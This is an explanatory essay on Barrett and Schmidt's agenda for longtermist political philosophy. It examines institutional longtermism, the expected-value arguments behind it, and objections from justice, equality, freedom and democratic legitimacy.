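# Barrett and Schmidt's agenda for longtermist political philosophy

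## What do Barrett and Schmidt propose, and why do they start from institutions?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, or, on its strong version, the key moral priority. In ordinary politics, a plan for the year 2100 counts as far-sighted, but longtermists have in mind people who may live thousands or even millions of years from now. Most writing on the subject concerns what individuals should do, such as where philanthropists should give their money. Longtermist political philosophy concerns institutions, meaning rule-governed social practices, whether formal (laws, public policies, constitutions) or informal (norms and conventions). One of its questions is whether we should judge a constitution partly by its effects on people in the very distant future.

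In *Longtermist political philosophy*, a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) set out to establish longtermist political philosophy as a field of research. Jacob Barrett, then at the institute, now teaches philosophy and political science at Vanderbilt University and works mostly on social reform. Andreas T. Schmidt is professor of moral and political philosophy at the University of Groningen. In *Andreas Schmidt takes the long view*, an interview with the Groningen university paper UKrant, he said that he contributes to work on the long term as a political philosopher, by studying how to build institutions that hold up in a crisis. The revised version is Schmidt and Barrett (2023), *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, dated by its accepted manuscript. Oxford University Press published it as chapter 26 of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays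 on Longtermism* (2025), a volume by supporters and critics of longtermism.

Barrett and Schmidt wrote their agenda to fill a gap. Political philosophers had written plenty about future generations, mostly in connection with climate change and intergenerational justice, but they rarely looked very far ahead. Longtermists considered the far future but reasoned mainly about how to do the most good, and had little to say about justice, legitimacy or democracy. Barrett and Schmidt think the two groups might learn from each other. They say several times that they are offering sketches for others to work out.

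### The standard case for longtermism

The usual argument for longtermism has three premises: people in the distant future matter morally, there may be very many of them, and people alive now can predictably affect how well the distant future goes.

The moral premise is largely a claim about discounting. Economists count future income for less than present income. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, accept this, because people will probably be richer later and an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. That reason doesn't apply to pain. Suppose you could prevent either the torture of one person a decade from now or the torture of two people a century from now, and the choice had no other effects. Greaves and her co-authors think it is clear that you should help the two. Schmidt and Barrett likewise hold that well-being should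 count for no less, or at most slightly less, merely because it comes later. They allow discounting on other grounds. The economist Tyler Cowen, for instance, thinks the yearly risk of human extinction is high enough that we should focus mainly on the next few thousand years, because anyone later is unlikely to exist.

Barrett and Schmidt's 2022 paper takes its estimate of the size of the future from *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021). If humanity stays on Earth, the expected number of future people is about 10^14, or 10,000 for every person alive today. An expected number is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years for which Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is 10^7 centuries, so the expected number is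 0.001 × 10^7 × 10^10 = 10^14.

Barrett and Schmidt then say, incorrectly, that the estimates run from 10^18 to 10^45 once we give even small probabilities to space settlement or to digital minds that can feel. In Greaves and MacAskill's paper, those figures are the sizes of two scenarios (an Earth with digital minds, and a Milky Way full of them) before weighting by probability. The expected numbers they use are 10^24 as a main estimate, 10^18 as a low one and 10^14 as a "restricted" one, which gives no credence to digital minds or space settlement. The main estimate is so high because big scenarios contribute far more to the average than small ones. Even a 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 people.

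Schmidt and Barrett advise taking these estimates with a "heavy grain of salt" and add that exact numbers are neither possible nor necessary. That seems right for the weak thesis, but the choice of number matters a good deal for the strong thesis, as Greaves and MacAskill's own comparisons show. Their benchmark for short-term good is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves about 0.025 lives per $100. Spending $100 on strengthening healthcare systems against an extinction-level pandemic adds 200 future lives on the low estimate, but 0.02 on the restricted estimate, slightly fewer than the bednets save. Further spending on asteroid detection does far worse on the restricted estimate. Work on the safety of advanced AI still does much better than bednets, at 100 lives per $100, but Greaves and MacAskill base that figure on expert judgment and say that no hard quantitative evidence exists.

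The remaining premise is about influence. The obvious way to affect the distant future is to prevent human extinction from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or AI. The other way is to put a surviving humanity on a better path, for example one with less climate damage or fewer repressive governments. Schmidt and Barrett add that it would be surprising if societies had already taken all such opportunities, since future people cannot press their interests by voting or buying things.

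The historian Roland Wenzlhuemer questions the starting point in an essay for the research centre global dis:connect. He notes that the argument also presupposes that humanity's survival and expansion over millennia has universal value, and that one can compare present suffering with supposed future well-being at all.

### From longtermism to institutional longtermism

If the premises are true, some choices made now have enormous expected value. To show that anyone ought to make them, the argument also needs a duty to do good. Consequentialists say that we must always do the most good. Schmidt and Barrett need only a weaker, *pro tanto* duty of beneficence, which carries real weight but which other duties can outweigh. Applied to institutions, this duty becomes what they call social beneficence, the principle that how much good institutions do is one central consideration in judging them.

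Political philosophers do not usually start there. Many follow John Rawls, who called justice the first virtue of institutions. Barrett (2022), in *Social Beneficence*, attacks this as an assumption that philosophers make at the outset without deriving it from any theory. He argues that justice does not override beneficence in principle, and does not typically outweigh it either, because the stakes of beneficence are often extremely high where institutions are concerned. (A more general version of this thought, the Stakes-Sensitivity Argument, says that when enough value is at stake, considerations other than good consequences largely give way.)

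Beneficence and justice also differ in kind. If I owe you compensation for a past wrong, my duty is directed, which means I owe it to you in particular and wrong you if I break it. I may also have to pay it myself, rather than have someone else pay. A duty of beneficence can be undirected, which means nobody in particular has a claim to its performance and it doesn't matter who does the good. (The 2022 paper uses the words "interpersonal" and "impersonal" for directed and undirected duties.) The case for longtermism relies on undirected duties, because most of the people whose lives are at stake may never exist, which makes it hard to owe them anything.

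Building on social beneficence, Schmidt and Barrett define institutional longtermism as the view that, when evaluating institutions, we should often give significant weight to their expected long-term effects. The wording is deliberately vague. "Often" allows that in many contexts the distant future makes no difference to the evaluation. "Expected" does not commit anyone to expected value theory, so someone who is risk-averse or ignores tiny probabilities can still accept the definition. "Significant weight" is neutral between the weak view, on which the long-term future is one important priority, and the strong view, on which it is the most important one. Schmidt and Barrett mainly have the weak view in mind, but they think every version recommends giving the long-term future much more weight than existing institutions do.

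Barrett and Schmidt also distinguish two time horizons. Medium longtermists look centuries to a few thousand years ahead, as Cowen does. Full longtermists look millions or billions of years ahead, either because they are optimistic about survival or because they think even a small chance of a vast future population should weigh heavily.

This distinction is new in the revised chapter, and several other formulations changed along with it.

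| | Barrett and Schmidt (2022 paper) | Schmidt and Barrett (revised chapter) |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The case for longtermism "is more robust" for institutions than for individuals | It "may be more robust" |
| Institutional longtermism | The long-term future is "a key moral priority" when building or shaping institutions | Long-term effects often deserve "significant weight" when evaluating institutions |
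| Horizon | The entire future | Medium and full longtermism, with separate assumptions |
| Value at stake in the future | "is massive" | "may be massive" |
| "Existential risk" | In use, for extinction and irrecoverable collapse | Dropped as a frequent source of confusion |

Most of these changes are ordinary caution, but the new definition also replaces a priority, which is about what people should work on, with a weight, which is about how they should assess something. Someone who thinks that a health ministry should spend nearly all its money on today's patients would probably object to the 2022 wording. They could accept the revised definition, provided that long-term effects count for a fair amount when we compare ways of setting up the ministry.

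### Why institutions matter for the long run

Schmidt and Barrett give four empirical reasons for thinking that anyone who cares about the distant future should care about institutions.

The most obvious reason to start from institutions is their scale. The United States federal budget for 2022 was roughly $6 trillion, including $754 billion for defence. The Chinese Communist Party rules about 1.4 billion people. States also make law and hold a monopoly on violence, so their budgets understate their power. According to the 2022 paper, longtermist philanthropy has grown but remains tiny by comparison.

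Institutions also have broad effects. A state with low corruption, sound ways of gathering knowledge and the capacity to provide public goods will cope better with pandemics, international crises and climate change. Barrett and Schmidt therefore call good institutions "all-purpose goods". A kleptocracy that diverts resources to a small elite is bad for its own subjects and, in expectation, worse at handling the next large risk. This breadth is useful to longtermists because good institutions help even when no one can foresee which risk will come next.

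Barrett and Schmidt start from institutions mainly because institutions can persist. Some, such as constitutions, last because their founders meant them to, while others last because they work. Social scientists use the term "path dependence" for the way past events, decisions, technologies and institutions constrain later ones. The US Constitution still limits what American governments can do, and many formerly colonized countries still struggle with dysfunctional institutions that the colonizers installed. Path dependence also shapes which institutions come next. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe a virtuous cycle in which inclusive economic systems tend to produce inclusive politics, which supports an inclusive economy. In the corresponding vicious cycle, those who profit from an extractive economy gain political influence and use it to make the economy more extractive.

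New technology could further extend the reach and lifespan of institutions. In the worst case, a totalitarian government might use AI-driven surveillance to lock in its power for a very long time.

Barrett and Schmidt became more careful about how far ahead this evidence reaches. In 2022 they wrote that institutions "have" long-term impacts, but in the revision they changed this to "can sometimes have". Their most striking support comes from persistence studies, which explain present social and economic outcomes by variables hundreds or thousands of years old, and they direct readers to critical reviews of this literature. Even if the findings are sound, they show only that old institutions had lasting effects. A reformer needs to know in advance which of today's options will have good effects. The founders of an institution might have shaped the next thousand years with no way of telling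 whether the effects would be good or bad.

Greaves and MacAskill draw much the same line in discussing what they call the washing-out hypothesis, which holds that the expected difference in value between two actions fades so quickly over time that near-term effects dominate. They concede that this is true of some decisions, but argue that it fails where the world could soon settle into one of several persistent states that differ in value, and where something people do now affects how likely each state is. A persistent state is one that can be expected to last extremely long once the world is in it. Extinction is the clearest case. Greaves and colleagues compare a persistent state to a hole on a windy putting green, where the ball rolls about on the turf but stays in the hole if it drops in.

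An ordinary institution, once established, is not very likely to last indefinitely. The US Constitution is less than 250 years old, people have amended it many times, and a revolution or conquest could end it. This record gives fairly good support to medium longtermism but hardly any to full longtermism.

Schmidt and Barrett reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. For full longtermism, they say, institutions would have to matter mainly by lowering the risk of extinction. That requires a view of population ethics on which it is good for the future to contain more happy lives, and some philosophers reject any such view. It arguably also requires the contested hypothesis that we live in a "time of perils", after which the yearly risk of extinction falls very low. Otherwise a disaster averted in this century will probably happen in a later one. For medium longtermism, it is enough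 that some institutions, such as bodies designed to represent future generations, have a reasonable prospect of making people better off over the next centuries if humanity survives. The full version of individual longtermism needs the same contested assumptions, so Schmidt and Barrett conclude that institutional longtermism is at least as well supported.

### Four objections that trouble institutions less

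The argument so far is aimed at people who already have longtermist sympathies, but Barrett and Schmidt also address people who distrust a duty to do good. They think familiar objections to beneficence apply with more force to individuals than to institutions. Greaves and MacAskill, by contrast, first argue about how a society should spend its resources and then say that much the same holds for an individual.

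One objection concerns collective action. Consequentialists often argue that we should stop eating meat because factory farming causes so much suffering, and critics answer that a single shopper makes no difference to how many animals a farm raises. Many longtermist goals could face the same problem because they need large numbers of people to act together. One purpose of institutions is to coordinate people. States can also fail to cooperate, as they often do over climate change, and Barrett and Schmidt claim only that institutions help.

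Consequentialists can reply that the shopper who doesn't buy a chicken usually saves none, but occasionally tips an order over some threshold and saves a huge number, so the expected benefit is still large. Applied to longtermism, this reply invites a charge of fanaticism, the pursuit of tiny probabilities of enormous value. Suppose you can either save 100 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble saves 10^15 × 10^-12 = 1,000 lives in expectation. If every life saved counts equally, expected value theory prefers the gamble by ten to one, even though it will almost certainly save nobody and the hundred will die. Many people find this absurd. A donation to an AI safety organisation may look uncomfortably similar, but Schmidt and Barrett say that institutions typically have a much larger chance of making a difference.

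Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic figures illustrate how much larger a government's chance of averting extinction is than a single donor's. They put the risk of extinction from a pandemic over the next hundred years at about 1 in 22,000, and suppose that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would cut it by one per cent. A government that paid for the whole programme would therefore have about a 1 in 2.2 million chance of averting extinction. A donor who paid for $100 of it would have a chance of roughly 1 in 5.5 quadrillion, thousands of times worse than the odds in the example. Sensible people will still disagree about whether a public body should spend $250 billion for a 1 in 2.2 million chance, leaving aside everything else that better healthcare does. The charge of fanaticism is much weaker against medium longtermism, because an institution that governs somewhat better for a few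 centuries has a decent chance of doing some good.

The next worry is that longtermism is too demanding. If beneficence is a weighty duty and the stakes are astronomical, a person might have to give up nearly everything else in life. Greaves and colleagues deny that longtermism requires large sacrifices from individuals. Schmidt and Barrett reply instead that there is less reason to worry about asking too much of an institution, and that institutions can lighten the total burden through economies of scale and a division of labour. This is true, but taxpayers fund institutions, and they can still be asked to give up too much. Schmidt and Barrett answer that longtermist institutions might demand different things of people without demanding more, and that they claim only that the worry is smaller for institutions than for individuals.

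The comparison looks strongest in the case of partiality. Most of us think that people may favour their friends and families, and strict impartiality seems to leave too little room for that. The political theorist Robert Goodin points out that we judge officials differently, and object when a legislator writes a law to suit her own child. Impartial beneficence therefore fits public office better than private life. But Goodin's point is about friends and family, and does not settle whether a state may favour its own citizens. As Schmidt and Barrett acknowledge, this leaves much of the question of partiality open, since most powerful institutions belong to particular nations.

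A more general objection, which Barrett and Schmidt raised against their own view in 2022, is that individuals have to reform institutions, so the worries about causal impact, fanaticism and demandingness may simply return for those individuals. For example, a woman might spend ten years campaigning for a national pandemic agency. The agency, if created, may have a fair chance of doing a great deal of good, but her own chance of tipping the decision may be minute, and she would still have given up ten years. Barrett and Schmidt responded that the worries still arise more directly and with greater force for individual longtermism.

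Barrett and Schmidt drop this rejoinder in the revised chapter. Their new definition makes it easier to set aside, because institutional longtermism is now a view about how to evaluate institutions, and someone can think the agency is an excellent idea without thinking that anyone must spend ten years on it. They also explicitly say they are not advising individual longtermists to concentrate on institutional change. As a result, the argument is now less relevant to the campaigner. It is more relevant to a legislator who will vote on the agency next week, since her vote has a real chance of affecting the outcome, takes little effort, and belongs to a role in which we already expect her to set aside her own attachments.

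## Do justice, equality and freedom count against giving weight to the far future?

Someone can accept social beneficence and still think that justice, rights or freedom should usually take priority when they conflict with it. Longtermists have a general reply, which Schmidt and Barrett adapt from Greaves and MacAskill and call the Stakes-Sensitivity Argument.

- Premise A: When the value at stake is very high, good consequences largely outweigh everything else that bears on the choice of institutions.
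- Premise B: When we choose among institutions that significantly affect the long-term future in expectation, the value at stake is very high.
- Conclusion: In those choices, good consequences largely settle which institutions we should have.

Premise A draws on what most people think about emergencies. During a war or after an earthquake, officials may do things that would violate people's rights on an ordinary day, because many lives depend on it. Philosophers who give justice or rights great weight can agree about earthquakes and still reject the premise as longtermists use it. After an earthquake, people will almost certainly die unless officials act. In the long-term cases, the value at stake is often high only in expectation, because the chance of averting extinction may be as small as the 1 in 2.2 million in Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic example. We can't infer from our reactions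 to earthquakes whether a chance that small could justify suspending anyone's rights.

Critics reject Premise B for different reasons. Some doubt that institutions can predictably affect the distant future. Others, such as the philosopher Jan Narveson, hold that adding happy people to the world is neither good nor bad. On that view, extinction is terrible for those who die, but the absence of the trillions who would otherwise have lived is no further loss. Much less is then at stake in preventing extinction, though not necessarily in improving life for whoever does live later. Still others refuse to add up small harms or risks across people, however many there are.

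### Curran's case against adding up small risks

Emma Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* develops this last position using contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an action is right if nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting it. Under this theory, people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and we must compare their complaints one at a time. A hundred headaches therefore cannot outweigh one death, since no single headache is as bad as dying.

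Curran asks us to imagine 100 million people who each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease. A cheap pill would remove the risk for all of them, saving 5,000 lives in expectation (100,000,000 × 0.00005). Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment would almost certainly cure him. We can treat the group or Arthur, but not both. Many longtermist projects are like the pill in that they slightly improve the prospects of a huge number of people.

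Contractualists disagree about how to handle risk. If they compare people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome (*ex ante*), Arthur's complaint of near-certain death is stronger than each competing complaint of a 0.005% risk. If they look at the possible outcomes (*ex post*), the case for the pill seems stronger, since about 5,000 people will die without it. But this holds only when the risks to different people are independent, which they aren't with an asteroid that either hits the Earth or misses. If the disease likewise kills either all 100 million people or nobody, no possible outcome has 5,000 deaths. Each of the 100 million complaints is then discounted to 0.005% of its full strength, so Arthur's is again the strongest.

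This reasoning has a consequence that Curran agrees is hard to believe. Suppose a city of ten million lies under a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing everyone, and a government can either protect the city or treat one dying patient. It would apparently have to treat the patient. Curran offers two replies. First, a government running many such schemes can be confident of saving lives at some point, so it can justify the programme as a whole. Second, evacuation plans work when a volcano erupts. They seldom save anyone only because eruptions are rare, so over a long enough period we can expect them to save lives. With the distant future, she says, we can't tell whether our efforts work at all, and a longer period doesn't help.

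She admits that the appeal to programmes has gaps. A dying patient would still take priority over a 70% chance of saving lives, and a useless project could be justified as part of a good programme. The point about evacuation plans seems more promising, but it may allow much of what longtermists want, since masks and vaccines also work when the disaster comes. Curran's argument is therefore much stronger against speculative attempts to steer the far future than against a ministry that prepares for pandemics.

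### Justice and people who may never exist

Curran assumes for the sake of argument that future people have the same sort of complaints as people alive now. Theorists of justice cannot take that for granted, because justice, on Scanlon's account, consists of directed duties, which are owed to someone, and most of the people at stake are merely possible. Many people also object to a state spending money on people who may never exist when there is so much injustice today.

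One answer is that spending to prevent catastrophes would help people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue for this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using American regulators' standard cost-benefit methods. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people or more, or about 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

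Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit as follows:

- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
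- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years brings it down to $646 billion.

About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive. If the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think is more realistic, the benefits are more than five times the cost. With a higher value for each life and a lower discount rate, they are more than twenty times the cost.

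The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley appeal to judgement here, asking us to picture an enormous number of worlds like ours and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. But on their cautious figures, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by only 0.062 points, about a thirtieth of the risk they assume for the decade. If the true risk were a tenth as high, the package would have to remove a third of it to break even.

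Their case answers the complaint about present injustice fairly well, particularly since pandemics hit disadvantaged people hardest. It would not persuade Curran's contractualist, because it adds up tiny reductions in risk across a whole population, and most of these risks would strike everyone together. It also leaves little for longtermism to add, which Shulman and Thornley welcome. They argue that a policy based on the overwhelming loss of future generations would justify cutting pensions and medical care for minuscule reductions in risk. They want governments to follow cost-benefit analysis instead, adding only what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the future. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion for refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

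Schmidt and Barrett also suggest that just institutions may have better long-run effects than unjust ones. Vicious cycles like the one Acemoglu and Robinson describe can block later improvements, and a society that ignores what some of its members know will probably learn more slowly. Schmidt and Barrett describe both points as speculative.

A more philosophical reply is that justice gives us undirected duties as well. If you could end the injustices in some faraway country by pressing a button, it seems that you ought to press it, whether or not you owe its inhabitants anything in particular. Rawls similarly thought that we have a natural duty to support just institutions. And if there is a duty to promote justice, we presumably have more reason to do what promotes more of it. Roger Crisp and Theron Pummer conclude that we should concentrate on low-income countries, where the same effort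 usually removes more injustice. Schmidt and Barrett extend this argument to the future. They suggest that if most of the people we can affect live in the future, the duty may make us "justice longtermists".

It is hard to say what a justice longtermist should aim at. If justice is merely the absence of injustice, as some philosophers think, then we have a reason to hasten human extinction, because a world without people contains no injustice. Other reasons could outweigh this one, but most people will deny that it is a reason at all. If justice is instead something positive that adds up across people, then we have a reason to create more people to increase justice, and a large country is more just than an equally well-governed small one. We could measure the proportion of people who live under just institutions, but then a single perfectly just village would rank above a world of ten billion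 in which nearly everyone enjoys justice. Or we could limit the duty of justice to whoever turns out to exist, but then it would give us no reason to prevent extinction. Schmidt and Barrett leave the puzzle unsolved.

Philosophers who prefer to speak of directed duties to future people face the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. Suppose a government decides to use up its natural resources rather than conserve them. Over a century or two, the decision affects who meets whom and when they have children, so different people come to exist. Those born into the depleted world have worse lives than other people would have had under conservation, but they would never have been born if the government had conserved. If their lives are worth living, the decision has not made them worse off, so it is unclear whom the government has wronged.

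Many political philosophers answer that we can still wrong people by bringing them into existence below some minimum standard, or in conditions that violate their rights. Others think we can owe duties to people under a description, such as "whoever lives here in 2300", much as a hospital has duties to its next patient without knowing who that will be. Neither answer helps if humanity dies out, because people who never exist can't fall below the minimum, fit the description or have a complaint about not existing. Extinction might well wrong the people alive at the time, but this gives us no reason to think, as many longtermists do, that it is much worse than a disaster that kills almost everyone and from which the survivors recover.

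Justice therefore supports leaving later people with decent institutions and a tolerable climate more clearly than it supports ensuring that later people exist. Even the first kind of support may be limited, because many theories of intergenerational justice require only that future people reach a minimum. Michael Blake and Laura Valentini also think we owe egalitarian justice only to those with whom we share coercive institutions, and these ties probably weaken further into the future.

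### Equality and economic growth

Egalitarians object to inequality for different reasons. Instrumental egalitarians object to its effects, such as lower well-being or worse political institutions, and their view doesn't conflict in principle with longtermism. Relational egalitarians object when some people dominate or subjugate others, which happens mainly between contemporaries. Relational egalitarians who think in terms of what we owe each other will therefore focus mostly on the present. Those who want less domination in the world can also care about the far future.

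Distributive egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to have less than others or, according to luck egalitarians, to have less through bad luck. This view gives odd results across generations. Parfit asked whether it matters that Inca peasants in the thirteenth century were worse off than people are now. Egalitarianism could also conflict with longtermism, because if future people will be richer than we are and the worst off have absolute priority, we should spend our money on ourselves rather than on them. Schmidt and Barrett reply that, on any plausible egalitarian view, very large gains in total welfare sometimes outweigh the interests of the worst off.

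The most developed dispute is about the effects of inequality. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2019) on his book *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen argues that economic growth will do more for the poor than traditional egalitarianism. He supports some redistribution, such as programmes against malnutrition, but opposes it where it damages growth. His main reason is that growth compounds. If the American economy had grown one percentage point less each year from 1870 to 1990, he says, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans. Joshua Kim, responding in Cato Unbound's *The Radicalism of Stubborn Attachments* (2019), agrees that growth matters but doubts that social welfare slows it, and asks Cowen for the evidence.

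Schmidt and Juijn (2023), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, examine the evidence for today's rich countries. In the short term, the case for reducing inequality is strong, because extra money does more for people who have less. Doubling a household's income raises life satisfaction by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, whatever its starting income. So raising one income from $10,000 to $20,000 does as much good as raising another from $80,000 to $160,000, for an eighth of the money.

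The same relationship weakens Cowen's argument somewhat. Income compounds, but if each doubling adds the same amount of well-being, steady growth raises well-being by only a constant amount each year. Schmidt and Juijn assume a gain of 0.1 points per doubling over time and compare growth rates of 3% and 4%. After 500 years, average well-being has risen by about 2.1 points in the slower economy and 2.8 in the faster one. They say the difference approaches a whole point, which slightly overstates it. A difference of 0.7 points for everyone would still matter a great deal, so it is important to know whether equality slows growth.

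Economists disagree about how inequality affects growth. Studies between 1994 and 2014 found positive and negative relationships about equally often. Schmidt and Juijn most trust a study of OECD countries by the economist Federico Cingano, who found that growth was about 0.15 percentage points a year higher for each one-point fall in the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. The effect came from the gap between the bottom 40% and everyone else, and Cingano did not find that growth suffers when the very rich get richer.

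Schmidt and Juijn worry that, over the very long term, inequality allows elites to capture political institutions, erodes trust, increases polarisation and, in rich countries, raises carbon emissions. These effects could make a society worse at handling catastrophic risks. They rightly call this part of the argument somewhat speculative. In the US House of Representatives, for example, polarisation has tracked income inequality with correlations of up to 0.95, but they accept that the causation may run the other way or that a third factor may explain both. They also can't tell whether faster growth makes extinction more likely, since it speeds up the development of dangerous technologies along with the means of controlling them. The two main parts of their case also point to different policies. The evidence on growth favours raising low incomes, while the worry about elite capture concerns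 the people at the top.

The concentration of wealth may become more important. Robeyns (2025) argues in *Why Economic Inequality Should be Central to Strategies for the Future* that humanity won't get much closer to ecologically sustainable development unless it tackles inequality, including extreme concentrations of wealth. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell expects AI to make wealth far more concentrated. He argues that if machines can truly replace workers, and no wars or other shocks break up large fortunes, almost everything will eventually belong to whoever was richest at the time of the change, or to their heirs. He thinks only a global, highly progressive tax on capital could prevent this, unless the rich become unusually generous.

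### Freedom and surveillance

Most people think that freedom limits what a state may do for the sake of good outcomes, so freedom can conflict directly with longtermism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an extreme case. So far, the technologies that could cause a global disaster have been expensive and difficult to make, but perhaps we have just been lucky. If people could build nuclear weapons or pandemic pathogens in their garages, one malicious person could kill millions. Bostrom asks whether we might then need a global surveillance state.

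Liberals think freedom consists in having options. Some ask only that nobody else blocks your options, while others ask that you actually be able to take them. Either way, a liberal can compare the options that surveillance closes off with those that people lose in a pandemic. Republicans think you are also unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with you, even if they never use it. An unaccountable state that watched everyone would dominate its citizens even if it never arrested an innocent person, so republicans would at least insist on strict control over whoever runs the surveillance.

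Libertarians tie freedom to property rights, including each person's ownership of themselves, and many treat these rights as limits on the pursuit of good outcomes. They allow force against someone who threatens others, so they can accept a raid on the garage, but they will find it much harder to justify watching the neighbours. Robert Nozick, the best-known libertarian philosopher, set aside the question of whether preventing "catastrophic moral horrors" might override rights, as Schmidt and Juijn note. Schmidt and Barrett therefore overstate his view when they say that even he held that it might.

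Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, develops the liberal approach into what he calls long-term liberalism. On this view, freedom should be a central goal of institutions, policies and social norms, and we should often be particularly concerned about how our choices affect freedom in the distant future. Schmidt cites a German Constitutional Court ruling that objected to the government's climate legislation because it left too much of the emissions reduction to later years and so threatened people's future freedom.

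Schmidt starts from the idea that freedom is valuable now because people change, learn by experimenting and disagree about how to live. He thinks the same will be true of later people, and we know even less about what they will want. He adds two arguments. The Scale Argument is that effects on future freedom matter greatly because so many people may live in the future. The Level Argument is that each of them may also have much more freedom than we do, for example because machines have taken over unwanted work. He also thinks longtermists should be liberals, because anyone unsure about what is valuable, or what the world will be like in 500 years, has good reason to leave later people with options and avoid locking in values that may turn out to be mistaken.

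The Level Argument is in tension with another of Schmidt's assumptions, that extra freedom counts for more when it goes to people who have little. He concedes that this assumption could favour the global poor today over very free people later. His main case for preventing extinction assumes that we have reason to create free people, and not only to make people free. If freedom is instead something we must respect in others, failing to create people violates nobody's freedom, and he grants that the reason to prevent extinction becomes much weaker. He describes the whole argument as an "initial case".

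He spends more time on what he calls the Swamping Objection, the worry that the freedom of billions or trillions of future people would always outweigh ours. His answer is largely empirical. Free institutions tend to persist, so the best way to secure freedom later is usually to protect it now, and he is sceptical of regimes that promise freedom after a few years of dictatorship. He also claims that most measures against catastrophes protect present freedom, because catastrophes destroy it. One of his examples is the Covid-19 lockdowns. But governments imposed those lockdowns to control the pandemic, so they also show how much a response to catastrophe can restrict freedom.

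Bostrom's surveillance state would be a much larger exception. It might prevent an enormous loss of freedom, but Schmidt's reasoning about persistence suggests it would be hard to dismantle once the danger had passed. A long-term liberal would have to estimate whether it would take away more freedom than it protected, and would probably want to try almost anything else first, such as restricting access to the dangerous materials.

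## Can institutions that serve the far future be legitimate and democratic?

A government may lack the right to impose a policy that protects the distant future, even if the policy wrongs nobody and restricts people's freedom only slightly. A government is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which means at least that it may use its power and, on some views, that people have a duty to obey it. Schmidt and Barrett think longtermism conflicts more starkly with legitimacy than with justice, equality or freedom.

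Longtermist institutions may struggle to meet the conditions set by the common theories of legitimacy. Followers of John Locke think a state needs the consent of the people it governs. Others, such as Thomas Christiano, think its decisions must come from a fair democratic procedure. John Rawls thought its constitution must have a public justification, one that all reasonable citizens can accept despite their different values. Only living people can consent, vote or accept a justification, and most of them have never agreed to longtermist priorities.

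Schmidt and Barrett could soften the conflict between longtermism and justice by treating justice as something to promote for later people as well as for us. They think this is less promising for legitimacy, which mainly limits what a government may do now. A government that rules without permission can't make up for that by helping later governments rule with permission.

### What living people would accept

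The public may already agree with more of longtermism than philosophers assume. Measures against pandemics and nuclear war also protect people alive today, so all reasonable citizens might accept them. In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?*, Martínez and Winter (2022) offer survey evidence for broader agreement. They asked over 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world and over 1,000 American adults to rate, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups and how much it should.

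Respondents in both samples wanted the law to protect people in the far future about two and a half to three times as much as they thought it does now, which is roughly as much as they thought it already protects present people. Among the academics, 74.5% agreed that the law has feasible and predictable ways to influence the world at least 100 years from now, and 40.9% agreed when the figure was 1,000 years. Martínez and Winter found similar views among liberals and conservatives, and they call legal longtermism "a democratic mandate".

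That goes too far. Harris's summary of the academics' survey notes that respondents also wanted more protection for the present generation, and thought it should have more protection than future generations. Respondents could rate every group higher without saying what they would give up. *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) comes closer to testing that trade-off. The 2,938 people it surveyed in ten countries endorsed putting future people's interests first in some lawmaking scenarios. But telling a researcher that you favour a law is different from voting for it. Schmidt and Barrett more cautiously say that the findings tentatively suggest a case for the legitimacy of the relevant legal reforms.

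### Emergencies and minimal justice

Another reply is that a government may legitimately do more when the stakes are high. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, distinguishes two levels of legitimacy. A government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, now and later. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways they can accept, which today usually means democratically and with respect for individual rights. When the two conflict in an emergency, Mittiga puts safety first, because democracy and rights can't survive for long without it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, even liberal democracies severely restricted movement and assembly. He thinks climate change is, or may soon be, grave enough to justify authoritarian measures if democratic ones fail. He points out that voters and protesters have defeated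 even modest carbon taxes.

Mittiga intends this as a warning to act before such emergencies arise. He also suggests that emergency powers should be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success and go no further than the crisis requires. According to his reply to Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace, *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (2025), they still reject such powers for climate change, partly because they consider them inherently dangerous.

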